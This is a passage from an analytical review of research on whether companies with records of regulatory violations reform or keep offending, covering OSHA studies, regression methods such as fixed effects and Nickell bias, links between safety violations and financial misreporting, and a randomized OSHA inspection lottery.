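### Do the worst companies reform?

The curves could fall because bad companies usually reform, but also because of chance, changes in enforcement or the loss of companies from the data. If bad companies do usually reform, an old record is a poor reason to distrust a company.

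Luck probably explains some of the apparent improvement among the worst Dutch chemical companies, but not most of it. A company that happened to have bad inspections early on, like the one with four, two and one violations, would look reformed because of regression to the mean. Bad luck is as likely to come late as early, though, so chance should produce about as many rising paths as falling ones. Among the 68 worst companies, violations were falling at 52 and rising steeply at nine. Even if late bad luck explains all nine rises, early bad luck would explain only about nine of the 52 falls, leaving more than 40 that need another explanation.

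Changes in enforcement are a more plausible explanation. The average number of violations per inspection fell from 2.15 in 2007 to 1.71 in 2021, but inspectors also seem to have checked fewer topics per visit over that period. Violations per topic checked rose from 0.26 to 0.33. The seven curves use violations per inspection, so checking fewer topics would have lowered all of them even if no company had changed its behaviour.

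Shorter inspections probably don't explain the whole fall, though. The average number of violations per inspection fell by about 40% from its peak in 2008. A drop of that size would take the worst group from 9.5 violations per inspection to about 5.6, but that group fell to about 3. Shorter inspections could explain the rest only if inspectors had cut back more at the worst companies than elsewhere, which would be odd for a safety inspectorate.

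The loss of companies from the data is harder to rule out. In most years inspectors visited only about 350 to 370 of the 567 companies, partly because some had closed, opened, or moved in or out of the Seveso rules. The worst group averaged 8.5 inspections per company, against 10.5 for the whole sample, so some of its companies may have been present for only part of the period. If the most careless ones closed early, the group's curve would fall even if none of the others improved. Comparing only companies present throughout would help to settle this.

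So some of the improvement is probably real, but it is unclear how much, and the data don't show whether fines, new managers or better equipment caused it. The old record could still have been useful despite the improvement, because at about 3 violations per inspection, the worst group would have remained well above the 2021 average of 1.7. The figure of 3 is uncertain, however, because Kluin and colleagues also describe the worst group's improved level as comparable to that of the group with the fewest violations.

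The steep fall in the American study is harder to interpret because the researchers counted cases that authorities brought rather than violations per inspection. If agencies brought fewer cases against the companies they had once pursued most, the count would fall even if those companies broke the rules as often as before.

Enforcement priorities can also increase the number of recorded violations. In *Exploring corporate violations through public data*, Oberheim, Davies and colleagues (2025) found a notable rise since 2020 in British penalties for weak controls against money laundering, particularly in real estate and business services. American patterns of financial violations were more stable. They think regulators' priorities play a role in such patterns, and it seems unlikely that compliance worsened across British estate agents all at once.

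Researchers can get around this problem by measuring pollution itself. UC Santa Barbara's *Egregious Emissions* describes research on American industrial plants over 15 years, which found that a small percentage of them emitted most of the toxic pollution year after year. That looks much more like persistence than reform. But heavy emissions can be legal, and they depend on what a plant makes and how much. A large smelter will keep emitting more than a small bakery even if its managers follow the rules carefully.

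## Regression studies that separate lasting traits from the effects of an offence

Group-based trajectory models show which companies improved and which got worse, but not why. With a regression, a researcher can estimate how much last year's offence matters after allowing for the type of firm and its circumstances. A simple version of the model is

P(yᵢₜ = 1) = αᵢ + ρyᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + βxᵢₜ

The left side is the chance that firm *i* offends in year *t*. On the right, αᵢ is the risk that comes from the firm's lasting traits, such as how careful its managers are, and it is the same every year whatever happened before. The term yᵢ,ₜ₋₁ equals 1 if the firm offended the year before and 0 if it didn't, so ρ is how much an offence raises or lowers the firm's risk the following year. The term xᵢₜ stands for conditions that vary, such as profits or competition in the industry, and β is their effect. If αᵢ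 is 5% and ρ is 3 percentage points, the firm's risk is 5% after a clean year and 8% after an offence, before any effect of conditions.

Persistent heterogeneity means that α differs between firms, and state dependence means that ρ isn't zero. Both can be true at once.

The coefficient ρ would be negative if punishment made a firm more careful, and positive if it provoked defiance. *Exploring the Relationship Between Profit-Squeeze and Occupational Safety and Health Violations* (Schell, 2005) describes another way ρ could be positive, in which one offence creates complications that lead to others, until the firm has a culture that supports lawbreaking. For example, a company that hides a leak from inspectors may have to falsify its records for years to keep it hidden.

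Carefulness can't be measured directly, but a regression that leaves out α overstates the effect of past offences. In the earlier example of 500 careful and 500 careless companies, the true ρ was zero, but a regression without α would estimate it at about 7 percentage points, the gap between the second-year offence rates of companies with and without a record. That gap exists only because careless companies were more likely to offend in each year.

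The usual remedy is to give each firm its own α, known as a fixed effect. The regression then compares each of a firm's years with that firm's average, so anything that never changes, such as its industry or a reckless founder who stays in charge, drops out. But this also discards the lasting differences between firms, which an inspector needs in order to decide which firms to visit. The method also assumes that α stays constant. If a firm slowly becomes more careless, its past offences will again partly stand in for its carelessness.

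### Opposite results from the same companies

*Persistent Heterogeneity or State Dependence?* (Simpson and Schell, 2009) applies both approaches to 55 American oil, steel, pulp and paper companies. It uses counts of the violations that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety agency, found at the companies' sites between 1993 and 2000. The companies averaged about nine violations a year, and the highest count was 161.

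Across all companies and years, a company's violations in one year had a weak positive correlation (0.13) with its violations the year before. When Simpson and Schell added fixed effects, the relationship became negative. Each extra violation in one year was associated with about 0.27 fewer the next year in 1993–1996, and about 0.32 fewer in 1997–2000. These figures barely changed when they also controlled for profits, union membership and the number of inspections.

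Two invented firms show how both results can be true.

| Violations | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful firm | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Careless firm | 9 | 11 | 9 | 11 |

Firms with more violations in one year tend to have more the next year. The careful firm averages 2.3 violations in the following year, and the careless firm averages 10.3. Within each firm, however, the relationship is negative, because a year above the firm's own average is always followed by a year below it. An inspector with time for only one visit a year should still visit the careless firm every year.

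Simpson and Schell concluded from the negative coefficients that OSHA's enforcement reduces later violations and that firms probably don't have a stable trait that makes them offend. The second conclusion doesn't follow, because fixed effects remove any stable trait before the regression estimates ρ. The estimate therefore can't show whether the trait exists. The two firms in the table differ by eight violations every year, yet a fixed-effects regression on them would still give a negative ρ.

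The conclusion about enforcement is subject to a statistical problem often called Nickell bias, after the economist Stephen Nickell, who analysed it in 1981. When the data cover only a few years, each year strongly affects a firm's average level of offending. An unusually bad year raises that average, which makes the years around it look good by comparison.

The same thing would happen with dice. Rolling each of 1,000 fair dice four times would give three pairs of consecutive rolls per die. Regressing each roll on the one before it, with a fixed effect for each die, would then give a coefficient of about −0.33, as if a high roll made the next one likely to be lower. In general, if the true effect is zero and there are *T* usable years per firm, the estimate will be about −1/*T*. That is only −0.05 with 20 years of data, but about −0.33 with three.

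Simpson and Schell had 150 observations of 55 companies in each period, or just under three years per company. The bias alone would therefore produce a coefficient of roughly −0.3, and they found −0.27 and −0.32. So their results are about what one would expect if last year's violations had no effect. They acknowledge that their sample was small but don't discuss this bias.

The positive correlation across companies between past and current violations is also weaker evidence of persistence than it seems. Companies with more violations in one year had more inspections the next (a correlation of 0.275), and companies with more inspections had more violations (0.504). These figures imply that among companies with the same number of inspections, the correlation between past and current violations would be about −0.01. The most likely reason is that companies inspected more often had more chances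 to be caught. But if OSHA inspected some companies more often because of their records, adjusting for inspections could hide some real persistence.

Kluin and colleagues report that the same companies' environmental violations followed a similar pattern. Anything unusual about these companies would affect both sets of violations, so this isn't independent confirmation.

The evidence that violations fall after an inspection is better. In *Longitudinal Patterns of Compliance with OSHA Health and Safety Regulations*, Gray and Jones (1991) studied manufacturing plants from 1972 to 1983 and estimated that OSHA inspections reduced expected citations at an inspected plant by 3.0 on average. More than half of the reduction came from an increase in the share of plants that complied.

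However, even a real fall in a firm's violations may not be due to enforcement. Gray and Scholz, in *A Behavioral Approach to Compliance*, found that injury rates tend to correct themselves over a few years. After a run of accidents, managers probably recognise that something is wrong without an inspection. If violations behave in the same way, ρ would be negative even for firms that OSHA never fined.

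### Industry, profits and half a century of antitrust cases

Nickell bias matters much less in data that cover decades. Simpson and Koper (1992) studied 38 companies charged with at least one serious antitrust violation between 1928 and 1981. They used event history analysis to estimate how a company's chance of being charged again changed with time and circumstances. They found some signs that companies were less likely to reoffend after a guilty verdict, and after antitrust offences became felonies rather than misdemeanours. But these results weren't robust, and industry characteristics had a much stronger effect than punishment.

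If a company stays in one industry, its fixed effect, α, includes everything about that industry that encourages price-fixing, such as having few competitors who all sell the same product. A company with a bad record may then be no worse than its competitors would be in its place. Simpson and Koper can't say whether a record distinguishes offenders from clean companies, because every company in their sample had already been charged.

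Baucus and Near (1991) used the same method on a broader group, which Kluin and colleagues list as 182 large American companies observed from 1974 to 1983. Their model fitted the data better when it included earlier offences, so a company's record added information beyond its size, industry and finances. This could be because offending made companies more likely to offend again, or because the record reflected a trait that nobody had measured.

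They also found that larger companies were more likely to offend, and so were companies whose financial performance was moderate or very good. This doesn't fit the popular theory that companies break the law when profits fall. Schell recounts that a study of 105 large firms in 1975 had found the opposite: violators performed worse than other companies in the five years before a trade complaint. The results may differ because of the type of offence. A struggling factory can save money by skipping safety repairs, whereas a company may need a strong market position to benefit from fixing prices. A regulator would have difficulty using profits to predict offences when researchers don't agree on whether more profitable companies are more or less likely to offend.

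### Whether companies break the same rule again

Most of these studies count all violations together, so they can't show whether a company fixed the violation it was cited for. A factory might put a guard on the saw an inspector complained about and still leave its chemicals unlabelled.

In *The re-occurrence of violations in occupational safety and health administration inspections*, Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues (2021) examined whether manufacturing plants violated the same safety standard again after being cited for it. They started with 23,499 inspections between 1992 and 2002 in which OSHA had cited a plant for a serious violation of at least one of 91 common standards, then checked later inspections of the same plant over the next ten years.

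Inspection records can understate how often companies repeat a violation, because many inspections deal only with a single complaint and a safety specialist may not look for problems with air quality. Mendeloff and colleagues found that, for the median standard, 4.0% of later inspections turned up another violation. When they kept only planned inspections of the right type, the median rose to 7.6%, and about a third of the standards exceeded 10%. Planned inspections found further violations of the limit on dust 30.9% of the time and of the general rule on machine guards 35.9% of the time, although two citations under such a broad rule may concern different machines.

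These rates rose slightly in the first few years, then stayed fairly stable for the rest of the ten. This fits a lasting trait, perhaps old presses that are difficult to guard, better than a temporary fear of fines. If fear had been the main influence, violations should have become steadily more common as it faded. The stability also suggests that an eight-year-old citation was about as useful a guide as a four-year-old one, which raises doubts about the Justice Department's practice of giving less weight to regulatory settlements after five years. However, a company facing prosecution may have changed more in that time than a factory's presses would.

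The study does not compare the cited plants with plants that had never broken the rule in question. If inspectors would also have found the violation at 7.6% of those plants, the earlier citation would predict nothing. Detection bias is another problem, because OSHA's inspectors read a plant's file before they visit and know what it did wrong last time. Mendeloff and colleagues suspect that inspectors' attention explains some of their odder results. In safety inspections, for instance, plants that had paid larger fines for a violation were more likely to be cited for it again. Fines that deter should have the opposite effect, but inspectors may look harder for violations they consider serious.

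In earlier research reviewed by Mendeloff and colleagues, OSHA inspectors found only about half as many violations at a plant's second inspection as at its first, and the number fell little after that. Plants may fix most of their problems once and then stop improving, but regression to the mean probably accounts for part of the drop, because OSHA was more likely to return to plants where the first inspection had gone badly.

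Fan, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Safety regulation enforcement and production safety*, examined whether companies that fix one problem also fix others. Their data cover 2,965 listed American manufacturers and 4,474 OSHA violations from 2000 to 2014. Each additional past violation was associated with a 7% lower rate of repeat violations (those of the same clause) but a 3% higher rate of other violations. The total rate was 2% higher, because repeats made up only about 3% of all violations.

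Fan and colleagues take this to mean that companies correct the exact fault an inspector found without making the workplace safer in general. That is plausible, but the increase in other violations could also come from leaving out α. The main regressions controlled for industry, year, state, company size and the number of inspections, but they didn't include a fixed effect for each company. A careless company will tend to have many violations, both old and new, even if the old ones had no effect on its later compliance.

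The fall in repeats is harder to explain by the omission of carelessness, which should increase repeats as well, so leaving it out would make the fall look smaller than it was. But the definition of a repeat may have exaggerated the fall. OSHA normally used that label only for violations within three years of the earlier case, while Fan and colleagues counted violations from all previous years. A company with a long but old record would therefore have had few chances to commit a "repeat", even if it kept breaking the same rules.

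As a check, they used the generalized method of moments, which uses earlier values of a variable to reduce the influence of unmeasured factors. The results pointed in the same directions, but the estimate for repeats was implausibly large. It implied that one extra past violation would lower the repeat rate by 0.0446 per 10,000 employees, when the average rate was only 0.034. The check therefore supports at most the direction of the effect.

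Past violations predicted future ones less strongly at companies that had paid larger average fines. Among companies certified under OHSAS 18001, a voluntary safety standard, those with more past violations had slightly fewer later ones. Certification may help companies learn from their mistakes, but the companies that choose to apply may already be the most willing to learn.

### Whether the record belongs to the firm or its people

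So far α has belonged to the company. If it really belongs to the managers, it should change when they leave.

Simpson and Koper (1997) examined repeat offending at 43 manufacturers, using antitrust cases from 1928 to 1981. Kluin and colleagues report that earlier violations predicted later ones, but that offending fell after a change of chief executive. Companies also offended more when their chief executive had a background in finance or administration. The fall after a change of chief executive gives some support to the Justice Department's view that misconduct under the same management deserves the most weight. However, boards sometimes replace a chief executive because the company has had a few bad years, and offending would then tend to fall whoever took over. The sample is also small, and Kedia, Luo and Rajgopal later examined chief executives in a study of 4,621 firms.

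The evidence from individual plants is mixed. Gray and Shadbegian (2005) cite research showing that plants with the same owner tend to have similar compliance, which suggests that head office matters. But they also cite a study in which changes of corporate ownership had little effect on compliance. If head office mattered a great deal, a plant's compliance should change when a different company buys it. Perhaps both findings arise because companies tend to own similar plants, and plants keep their local managers and equipment when they are sold. If so, a company that buys a plant with a bad safety record should expect the problems to continue unless it addresses them.

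Repeat misconduct by individuals is easier to study among financial advisers, because American regulators keep public records that track them from one employer to the next. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), Egan, Matvos and Seru used these records to study all advisers in the United States from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and these advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Roughly half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year.

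The advisers who moved tended to join firms that already had higher rates of misconduct, which makes it difficult to separate the adviser's effect on misconduct from the firm's. An adviser who offends again at a new employer may be dishonest, or may have joined a firm whose managers tolerate misconduct. A regression could give every adviser and every firm its own α and estimate both from advisers who change jobs, but the estimates could still be biased if advisers move around the time their own behaviour changes.

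A regulator can use the hiring pattern even without an answer, because a firm that recruits many advisers with misconduct records has probably become riskier.

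## Tests of whether violations in one area of law predict violations in another

A company's lasting tendency to offend could be limited to one area of law or extend across several. A factory whose old presses are hard to guard will keep breaking the rule on machine guards, but that is no reason to doubt its accounts. If its managers reward whoever meets the monthly target without asking how, then its machine guarding, waste disposal and accounting could all suffer.

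Whether violations in one area of law predict violations in another matters when people judge a company by a record from a different field, as critics do when they cite the history of social media to predict how technology companies will handle AI. If they do, the cause is probably general to the firm, such as its culture, its internal controls or the pressure on its managers. Otherwise, a long list of pollution fines is a reason to check the company's environmental compliance but little else. Baucus and Near found that mostly the same characteristics predicted each kind of offence, which suggests a general cause, but only indirectly.

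### From safety and pollution to false accounts

Kedia, Luo and Rajgopal (2017), in *Profiling*, tested whether listed American companies with the worst records of product safety, antitrust, labour and environmental violations were more likely to misreport their finances afterwards. They used federal data on violations from 1994 to 2011.

For each year, the researchers ranked a company against others in its industry from 1 to 10 in each of the four areas, with 10 marking the worst tenth. They added the ranks to get a score from 0, for a company with no violations, to 40. They averaged this score over five years so that a single bad year counted for less than repeated violations. They then used a regression to estimate how the average was related to misreporting in the following year, adjusting for the company's size, age, profits, debt, growth, auditor, industry and other factors.

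The score reflects more than violations. The environmental rank is based on toxic emissions relative to sales, which can be legal, and the labour rank includes injury rates.

Kedia and colleagues measured misreporting in four ways. Two use restatements, in which a company corrects its published accounts. The other two are enforcement by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, and shareholder class actions. The table shows the yearly chance of each for a company with an average record and for one with a record one standard deviation worse.

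| Type of misreporting | Average record | Worse record | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any restatement | 12% | 13.1% | 9.2% |
| Restatement of inflated profits | 0.8% | 0.9% | 12.5% |
| SEC enforcement | 0.44% | 0.55% | 25% |
| Shareholder class action | 0.9% | 1.0% | 11.1% |

The paper's introduction gives 12.5% as the increase for restatements in general, but its detailed results show that this figure applies only to restatements of inflated profits. The percentages are also rough. The regression coefficient for SEC enforcement implies an increase of about 20%, not 25%.

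Most companies scored zero, so a record one standard deviation worse than average was still fairly mild, at about 2 points out of 40. The largest repeat offenders, including Caterpillar and Pfizer, averaged about 20. If the formula holds for scores that high, a company with their record would have about a 0.85% chance of SEC enforcement each year, about twice the 0.4% chance for a similar company with a clean record.

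Much of the link seems to come from the industry. When Kedia and colleagues added the average record of the other companies in the same industry, the company's own record mattered much less. By their coefficients, a company record one standard deviation worse was associated with an increase of only about 3% in the chance of a restatement and 11% in the chance of SEC enforcement. For an industry record one standard deviation worse, the increases were roughly 34% and 45%. If an investigator could check only one of the two records, the industry's would probably be more useful.

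They also separated the chief executive's effect from the company's by studying 298 executives who had each run more than one company. For restatements of any kind, the company's record still predicted misreporting, and the executive made no detectable difference. For inflated profits, the executive predicted misreporting and the company's record made no detectable difference. Both predicted SEC enforcement and, less clearly, class actions.

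Perhaps sloppy bookkeeping stays with a company when its chief executive leaves, while a willingness to inflate profits follows the chief executive to the next job. But the sample is small, and companies may hire chief executives whose habits match their own.

### What a 25% increase means for an investigator

How much a 25% higher likelihood helps an investigator depends on the base rate. Suppose the SEC pursues 1% of all companies for misreporting each year, and 1.25% of those with the worse record. An investigator who picked 1,000 companies at random would expect to find 10 that the SEC pursued that year. One who picked 1,000 companies with the worse record would expect to find 12 or 13, and would still investigate more than 980 that the SEC did not pursue.

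The real figures are less favourable. Going from 0.44% to 0.55% means about one extra offender for every 900 companies investigated.

Other ways of predicting fraud also produce many false alarms. In *The Cost of Fraud Prediction Errors*, Beneish and Vorst (2022) compared seven models and found that even the best produced more than 100 false alarms for each fraud they caught. Newer models had nearly double the success rate of the M-Score, which Beneish devised in the late 1990s, but produced far more false alarms, according to the Kelley School of Business, where Beneish teaches. Beneish and Vorst concluded that the M-Score was the most economical model for investors. Beneish was judging his own model, but the trade-off between catching more fraud and raising more false alarms exists whichever model is best.

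A weak signal can still justify a modest response. An auditor might reasonably spend an extra day on a client with a bad safety record, but barring every such company from selling shares would be excessive, since nearly all of them would have honest accounts. The same relative increase is far more useful for predicting a common offence. If 40% of factories broke a safety rule each year, a 25% increase would raise that to 50%, and an inspector would find ten more violators in every 100 visits.

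### Penalties, restatements and unpaid wages

A more recent study used Violation Tracker to follow 6,297 listed American companies from 2000 to 2019. The researcher left out SEC penalties, then matched companies that had paid some other federal penalty in a given year with unpenalised companies that were in the same industry and similar in age, profitability and debt. The penalised companies were about 7.5 percentage points more likely to restate their accounts in a later year. The average for all companies was 22%.

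This difference is larger than the one Kedia and colleagues found, but it is harder to use. Before matching or adjustment, the gap was only about two percentage points, so someone who just looked up penalties would have learned little. A later restatement may also correct accounts that were already false when the company paid the penalty. Then the penalty helps to reveal old misconduct and doesn't predict new misconduct. Kedia and colleagues dated each case by the year of the false accounts, which is a better test, although some of the misreporting they counted as later had probably begun earlier and continued.

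In *Noncompliance with non‐accounting securities regulations and GAAP violations*, Choi, Young and Zhang (2019) found that companies that had broken securities rules unrelated to accounting were more likely to restate their accounts than comparable companies that had complied. These two areas of law are closely related, however, and the SEC enforces both, so an investigation into one could easily uncover a problem with the other.

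All these results could come from a lasting culture of rule-breaking or from temporary pressure, and timing should help tell the two apart. A company about to miss its profit target might inflate its accounts and withhold overtime pay in the same year, then stop both when business improves. A company with a culture of rule-breaking should have violations in other years as well.

Raghunandan (2019), in *How Are Non-Financial and Financial Misconduct Related?*, found that companies tended to commit financial misconduct in the same years as offences that save money quickly, such as underpaying workers or putting off required maintenance, but not in the years before or after. Offences that take longer to pay off came only after the financial misconduct had begun. Raghunandan concluded that incentives explained the link better than culture did. The link between underpayment and false accounts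 was also stronger in higher-wage industries, where wage violations are less likely to result from carelessness.

If violations in one area of law predict violations in another, wage violations could give early warning of fraud already under way. OSHA might carry out almost 40,000 investigations a year, compared with about 1,000 by the SEC, and its cases take much less time because it doesn't have to prove intent.

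The published version of this research, from 2021, has a different result on timing. It covers large companies from 2004 to 2015 and uses the start and end dates of each case of underpayment. While companies were underpaying workers without being caught, they were about 45% less likely to commit financial misconduct. After the authorities caught them, they were about 7.5% more likely to commit it than in years without wage violations. The suggested explanation is that a company that can no longer boost its profits by underpaying workers manipulates its accounts instead.

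The 45% fall is large, but the 7.5% rise is small in absolute terms. The average rate of financial misconduct in these data was 4%, so a company caught underpaying its workers would have a rate of about 4.3%. Penalties for safety, environmental and consumer violations didn't predict financial misconduct.

The wage study's result may differ from that of Kedia and colleagues because only the wage study used fixed effects, which remove lasting differences between companies. Both results would make sense if some companies are generally worse than others at complying with the law, but a new safety fine doesn't mean that a company is worse than usual that year. The fine would then help an investor choose between two companies, but would be little use for judging when one company has become more likely to break the law.

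Culture and pressure may also work together. In the published wage study, companies were more likely to underpay workers in years when they barely met analysts' profit forecasts, and this effect was stronger at companies with a recent history of other violations.

### Exposure, weak controls and closer scrutiny

Large, complicated companies could have more safety violations and more accounting errors simply because they have more plants to inspect and more subsidiaries whose books could contain errors. Kedia and colleagues adjusted for market value, which had no clear relationship with restatements in their data, so it can't explain the link between violations and restatements. But market value was strongly related to SEC enforcement and class actions, so those results depend more on the adjustment being right.

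A second test compared companies that had a record of violations with similar companies in the same industry and year that didn't. The record still predicted restatements and SEC enforcement, but not inflated profits or class actions. Neither method accounts for the number of plants or subsidiaries, which can differ greatly between two companies worth $5 billion each. Differences in exposure could therefore explain some of the remaining association.

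Weak internal controls and bad culture are separate possible causes of misconduct across different areas of law. A company that never checks its safety paperwork may not check its invoices either, even if all its employees are honest. The difference matters to a company trying to reform, because hiring more auditors won't help much if managers tell them to ignore violations.

Kedia and colleagues adjusted for whether companies had reported a serious weakness in their financial controls, and the link between past violations and class actions remained. Weak controls could still explain the link, because reported weaknesses didn't clearly predict class actions and so may be a poor measure of how weak a company's controls were. When they adjusted instead for how well a company's board was protected from its shareholders, the link was no longer statistically significant, though that sample was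 much smaller.

Closer scrutiny is harder to rule out as an explanation for the correlation. A company that one agency has caught may attract attention from other agencies, reporters and shareholders' lawyers, who then find its accounting problems. SEC officials told Kedia and colleagues anonymously that the agency relied mainly on tips from whistleblowers, not on other agencies' lists of violations. This weakens that explanation, but whistleblowers may be more willing to come forward at a company that is already in trouble.

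The SEC also seems to concentrate on particular industries at particular times. Research by Hae Mi Choi and co-authors, described in Loyola University Chicago's *Finding patterns*, found that SEC enforcement comes in waves across companies in the same industry. This might explain part of the strong link between an industry's record and SEC enforcement. It is a less convincing explanation for restatements, most of which never lead to an SEC case.

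Employees' ratings of their companies can be used to measure culture without regulators' data. Researchers reported on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017) that ratings from the year of a fraud and the year before it predicted SEC fraud cases and class actions. Employees' opinions don't depend on which companies the SEC is watching, so this is good evidence that something inside the company matters. It may not be a lasting trait, however, because the researchers expected the ratings to change with the pressure to meet targets.

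### How much a clean record is worth

A company may have a clean record only because nobody inspected it or because researchers missed its violations. Kedia and colleagues' list of the largest companies with no violations between 1994 and 2011 includes Dow Chemical and DuPont, whose plants had to report toxic emissions. It also includes the food processor ADM, which pleaded guilty to price-fixing in 1996. Most likely, the researchers failed to match some violations to the right company. Random errors like these would make the link between past violations and misreporting look weaker than it was. They would also mislead anyone who used the list to find safe companies.

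Iwata, Laurmaa and Hisano (2026), in *No Data Is Not No Risk*, tried to find risky companies among those with no record. Two of the three work for RepRisk, whose database of reported misconduct and other incidents the study used. Only about a third of the 297,642 companies in it had a recorded incident since 2007. The share was 10% for software companies and 76% for airlines. It was 15% for listed companies worth less than $10 million and 66% for those worth between $1 billion and $10 billion. Airlines are much more likely than software companies to make the news when something goes wrong, though they may well also cause more harm.

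The researchers gave a model information through the end of 2024 and had it rank companies by how likely they were to have a recorded incident in 2025. The model used a map of 14 million ownership links between companies and funds. Each company's score depended partly on others up to three links away, so a subsidiary could get a high score because of a scandal at its parent. Training treated companies without a recorded incident as unknown cases rather than innocent ones.

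About 9% of the companies had an incident in 2025. Among the tenth that the model ranked as riskiest, the rate was about 3.5 times as high. Among the tenth ranked as riskiest by a simpler model, which used the companies' own characteristics but no links, it was only 1.6 times as high.

A company's own record was still a strong predictor. About 3.4% of companies with no incident before 2024 had one in 2025, compared with 19% of those with at least one earlier incident and 60% of those with ten or more. But the first group was so large that it made up roughly a third of all companies with an incident in 2025.

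Ownership links helped the model predict which companies with no recorded incident before 2024 would have one that year. Among the tenth of these companies that it ranked highest, 8% had an incident. That was more than twice the average for companies without a record, but well below the 19% for companies with one.

The model predicts recorded incidents, so it may partly have learned which companies get noticed. Counting a company's ownership links, without considering what the linked companies had done, picked out a group with 2.35 times the average rate. That probably reflects size and publicity more than misconduct. Including the linked companies' records raised the figure to about 3.4, which suggests that their conduct, or at least the coverage of it, also helped predict incidents.

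The links between parent companies and their current subsidiaries were the most useful. This fits the idea that misconduct spreads through shared management, though it may also reflect that reporters who investigate a parent company often look at its subsidiaries too. Either way, an inspector has some reason to be less reassured by a subsidiary's clean record if its parent has a long record of violations.

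## Experiments and before-and-after studies of inspections, settlements and monitors

A company's record describes what it did before the authorities stepped in. If an inspection or settlement changes how the company behaves, the record becomes less useful for predicting what it will do next. How much less useful depends on how well the intervention works and how long its effects last.

The effect of inspections and sanctions on reoffending is hard to measure because regulators tend to target the worst companies. Simpson, Garner and Gibbs (2007), in *Why Do Corporations Obey Environmental Law?*, followed American companies with permits to discharge pollutants into water. Those with the worst records received more inspections and sanctions, but these had little effect on whether they reoffended. As with Hunter's finding on fines, the sanctions may have reduced these companies' offending but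 still left it higher than that of other companies.

Simpson and her co-authors also asked managers what they would do in invented scenarios. Here formal sanctions substantially affected their answers, as did their ethical views and effective compliance systems inside the company. Managers may overstate their respect for the law in a questionnaire, or real sanctions may be milder and slower than the ones they imagined.

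In the best-known review of research on corporate deterrence, published in 2016, Schell-Busey, Simpson, Rorie and Alper found no consistent evidence that punishment alone reduces offending. Combinations of measures, such as inspections alongside penalties and help with compliance, worked better. But regulators rarely decide at random whom to inspect or punish, which limits the reliability of the underlying studies and therefore of the review.

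### A lottery for safety inspections

From 1999 to 2014, OSHA ran an inspection programme that *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) treats as a natural experiment. For most of that period, OSHA surveyed between 60,000 and 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries each year about their injuries. It put the roughly 3,500 with the highest injury rates on a first list and about 7,000 more on a second. Each local office entered the number of workplaces on the first list that it had time to inspect, and OSHA's software picked that many at random. An office that finished the first list moved on to the second.

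Most offices could inspect only part of a list, so software selected workplaces from it at random. For the lists from 2001 to 2010, Johnson and colleagues compared 6,977 cases in which a workplace was selected with 9,164 in which it wasn't. Every workplace was listed because of a bad year, so both groups should have drifted back towards normal at the same pace (regression to the mean). Any further difference between them must come from the inspections or from luck.

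Each inspection led to 2.4 fewer injuries serious enough to keep a worker off the job over the next five years, a fall of 9%. The researchers estimated the benefit to society at roughly $125,000 per inspection, about 35 times what it cost OSHA (quoted in Conversable Economist, *Improving Regulatory Targeting*, 2024).

The lottery is good evidence that inspections reduce injuries, but the size of the effect is less certain. Workplaces that the software selected had about 3.5% fewer serious injuries than the others. This understates the effect of an inspection, because by the fourth year after the lottery only 78% of the selected workplaces had received one under the programme, as had 28% of the others. Dividing 3.5% by the 50-point gap gives an effect of about 7%, and the researchers' method gives 9%. The 3.5% was only about twice its standard error, so the true effect of an inspection could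 plausibly be between almost nothing and about 17%.

An earlier analysis, which followed the plan the researchers had published in advance, found a smaller fall in injuries, of 4% or 0.8 per inspection. It covered a slightly shorter period and did not adjust for inspections in the comparison group, according to Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*. Arnold Ventures, which funded the work, called the result highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence because it narrowly missed statistical significance. A separate experiment in California makes the larger figure more believable. Johnson, Levine and Toffel's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024) reports that injury rates there fell by 9.4% and injury costs by 26% after random inspections.

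Employers report the injury figures themselves, and they might report fewer injuries after an inspection to avoid another one. However, the effect grew slightly when the researchers left out every workplace that OSHA had ever cited for bad record-keeping.

A bad record keeps most of its predictive value even after a 9% fall in injuries. Workplaces on the first list averaged 12.8 injuries per 100 full-time workers that led to time off, lighter duties or a transfer, compared with 2.3 across all private workplaces. A 9% fall would bring the 12.8 down to about 11.6, still five times the average. Regression to the mean probably lowered the rate by more than the inspections did. An inspector who learns that a workplace has been visited since its bad year should therefore expect only slightly fewer injuries there than the record alone would suggest.

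The threat of an inspection alone seems not to have reduced injuries. Workplaces just above the cut-off for a list were about 30 percentage points more likely to be inspected than those just below it. But among workplaces that OSHA never selected, those above the cut-off had no fewer injuries afterwards than those below. This may only be because OSHA didn't tell workplaces they were on a list until an inspector arrived, so managers had little reason to feel threatened.

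Real inspections, by contrast, seem to have had effects beyond the inspected site. The Department of Labor's *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects* describes research that used the same lottery and found that one more inspection at a company with several sites lowered the rate of serious injuries at its other sites by 2.2%. Head offices presumably pass on what they learn from a visit. Because OSHA chose the sites at random, this is some of the best evidence that a workplace's safety depends partly on the company that owns it.

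These findings concern injuries, and a company can have many injuries without breaking a rule. The Regulatory Review's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* (2013) reports that targeting by injury rate alone sends OSHA to many firms that comply fully and misses dangerous firms that report their injuries inaccurately or have so far been lucky. The lottery therefore shows that an outside intervention can make workplaces safer, but not that it makes companies more law-abiding.

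### A forecast compared with a record

OSHA chose which workplaces to inspect based on their injury rates in a single year, two years earlier. Johnson and colleagues estimated how many injuries the same number of inspections would have prevented if OSHA had ranked the workplaces on its lists in other ways.

| Workplaces that OSHA inspects first | Injuries prevented, relative to OSHA's actual rule |
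|---|---|
| Highest injury rate two years earlier (the actual rule) | 1.0 |
| Most injuries over the previous four years | 1.9 |
| Most injuries predicted for the next five years | 2.1 |
| Largest predicted benefit from an inspection | 2.2 |

The predictions came from Super Learner, a machine-learning method that combines several statistical models. The researchers split the workplaces in the lottery in half and trained the method on those in one half that the software hadn't selected, so that it would predict what happens without an inspection. They tested it on the other half, and repeated the process with 250 different splits.

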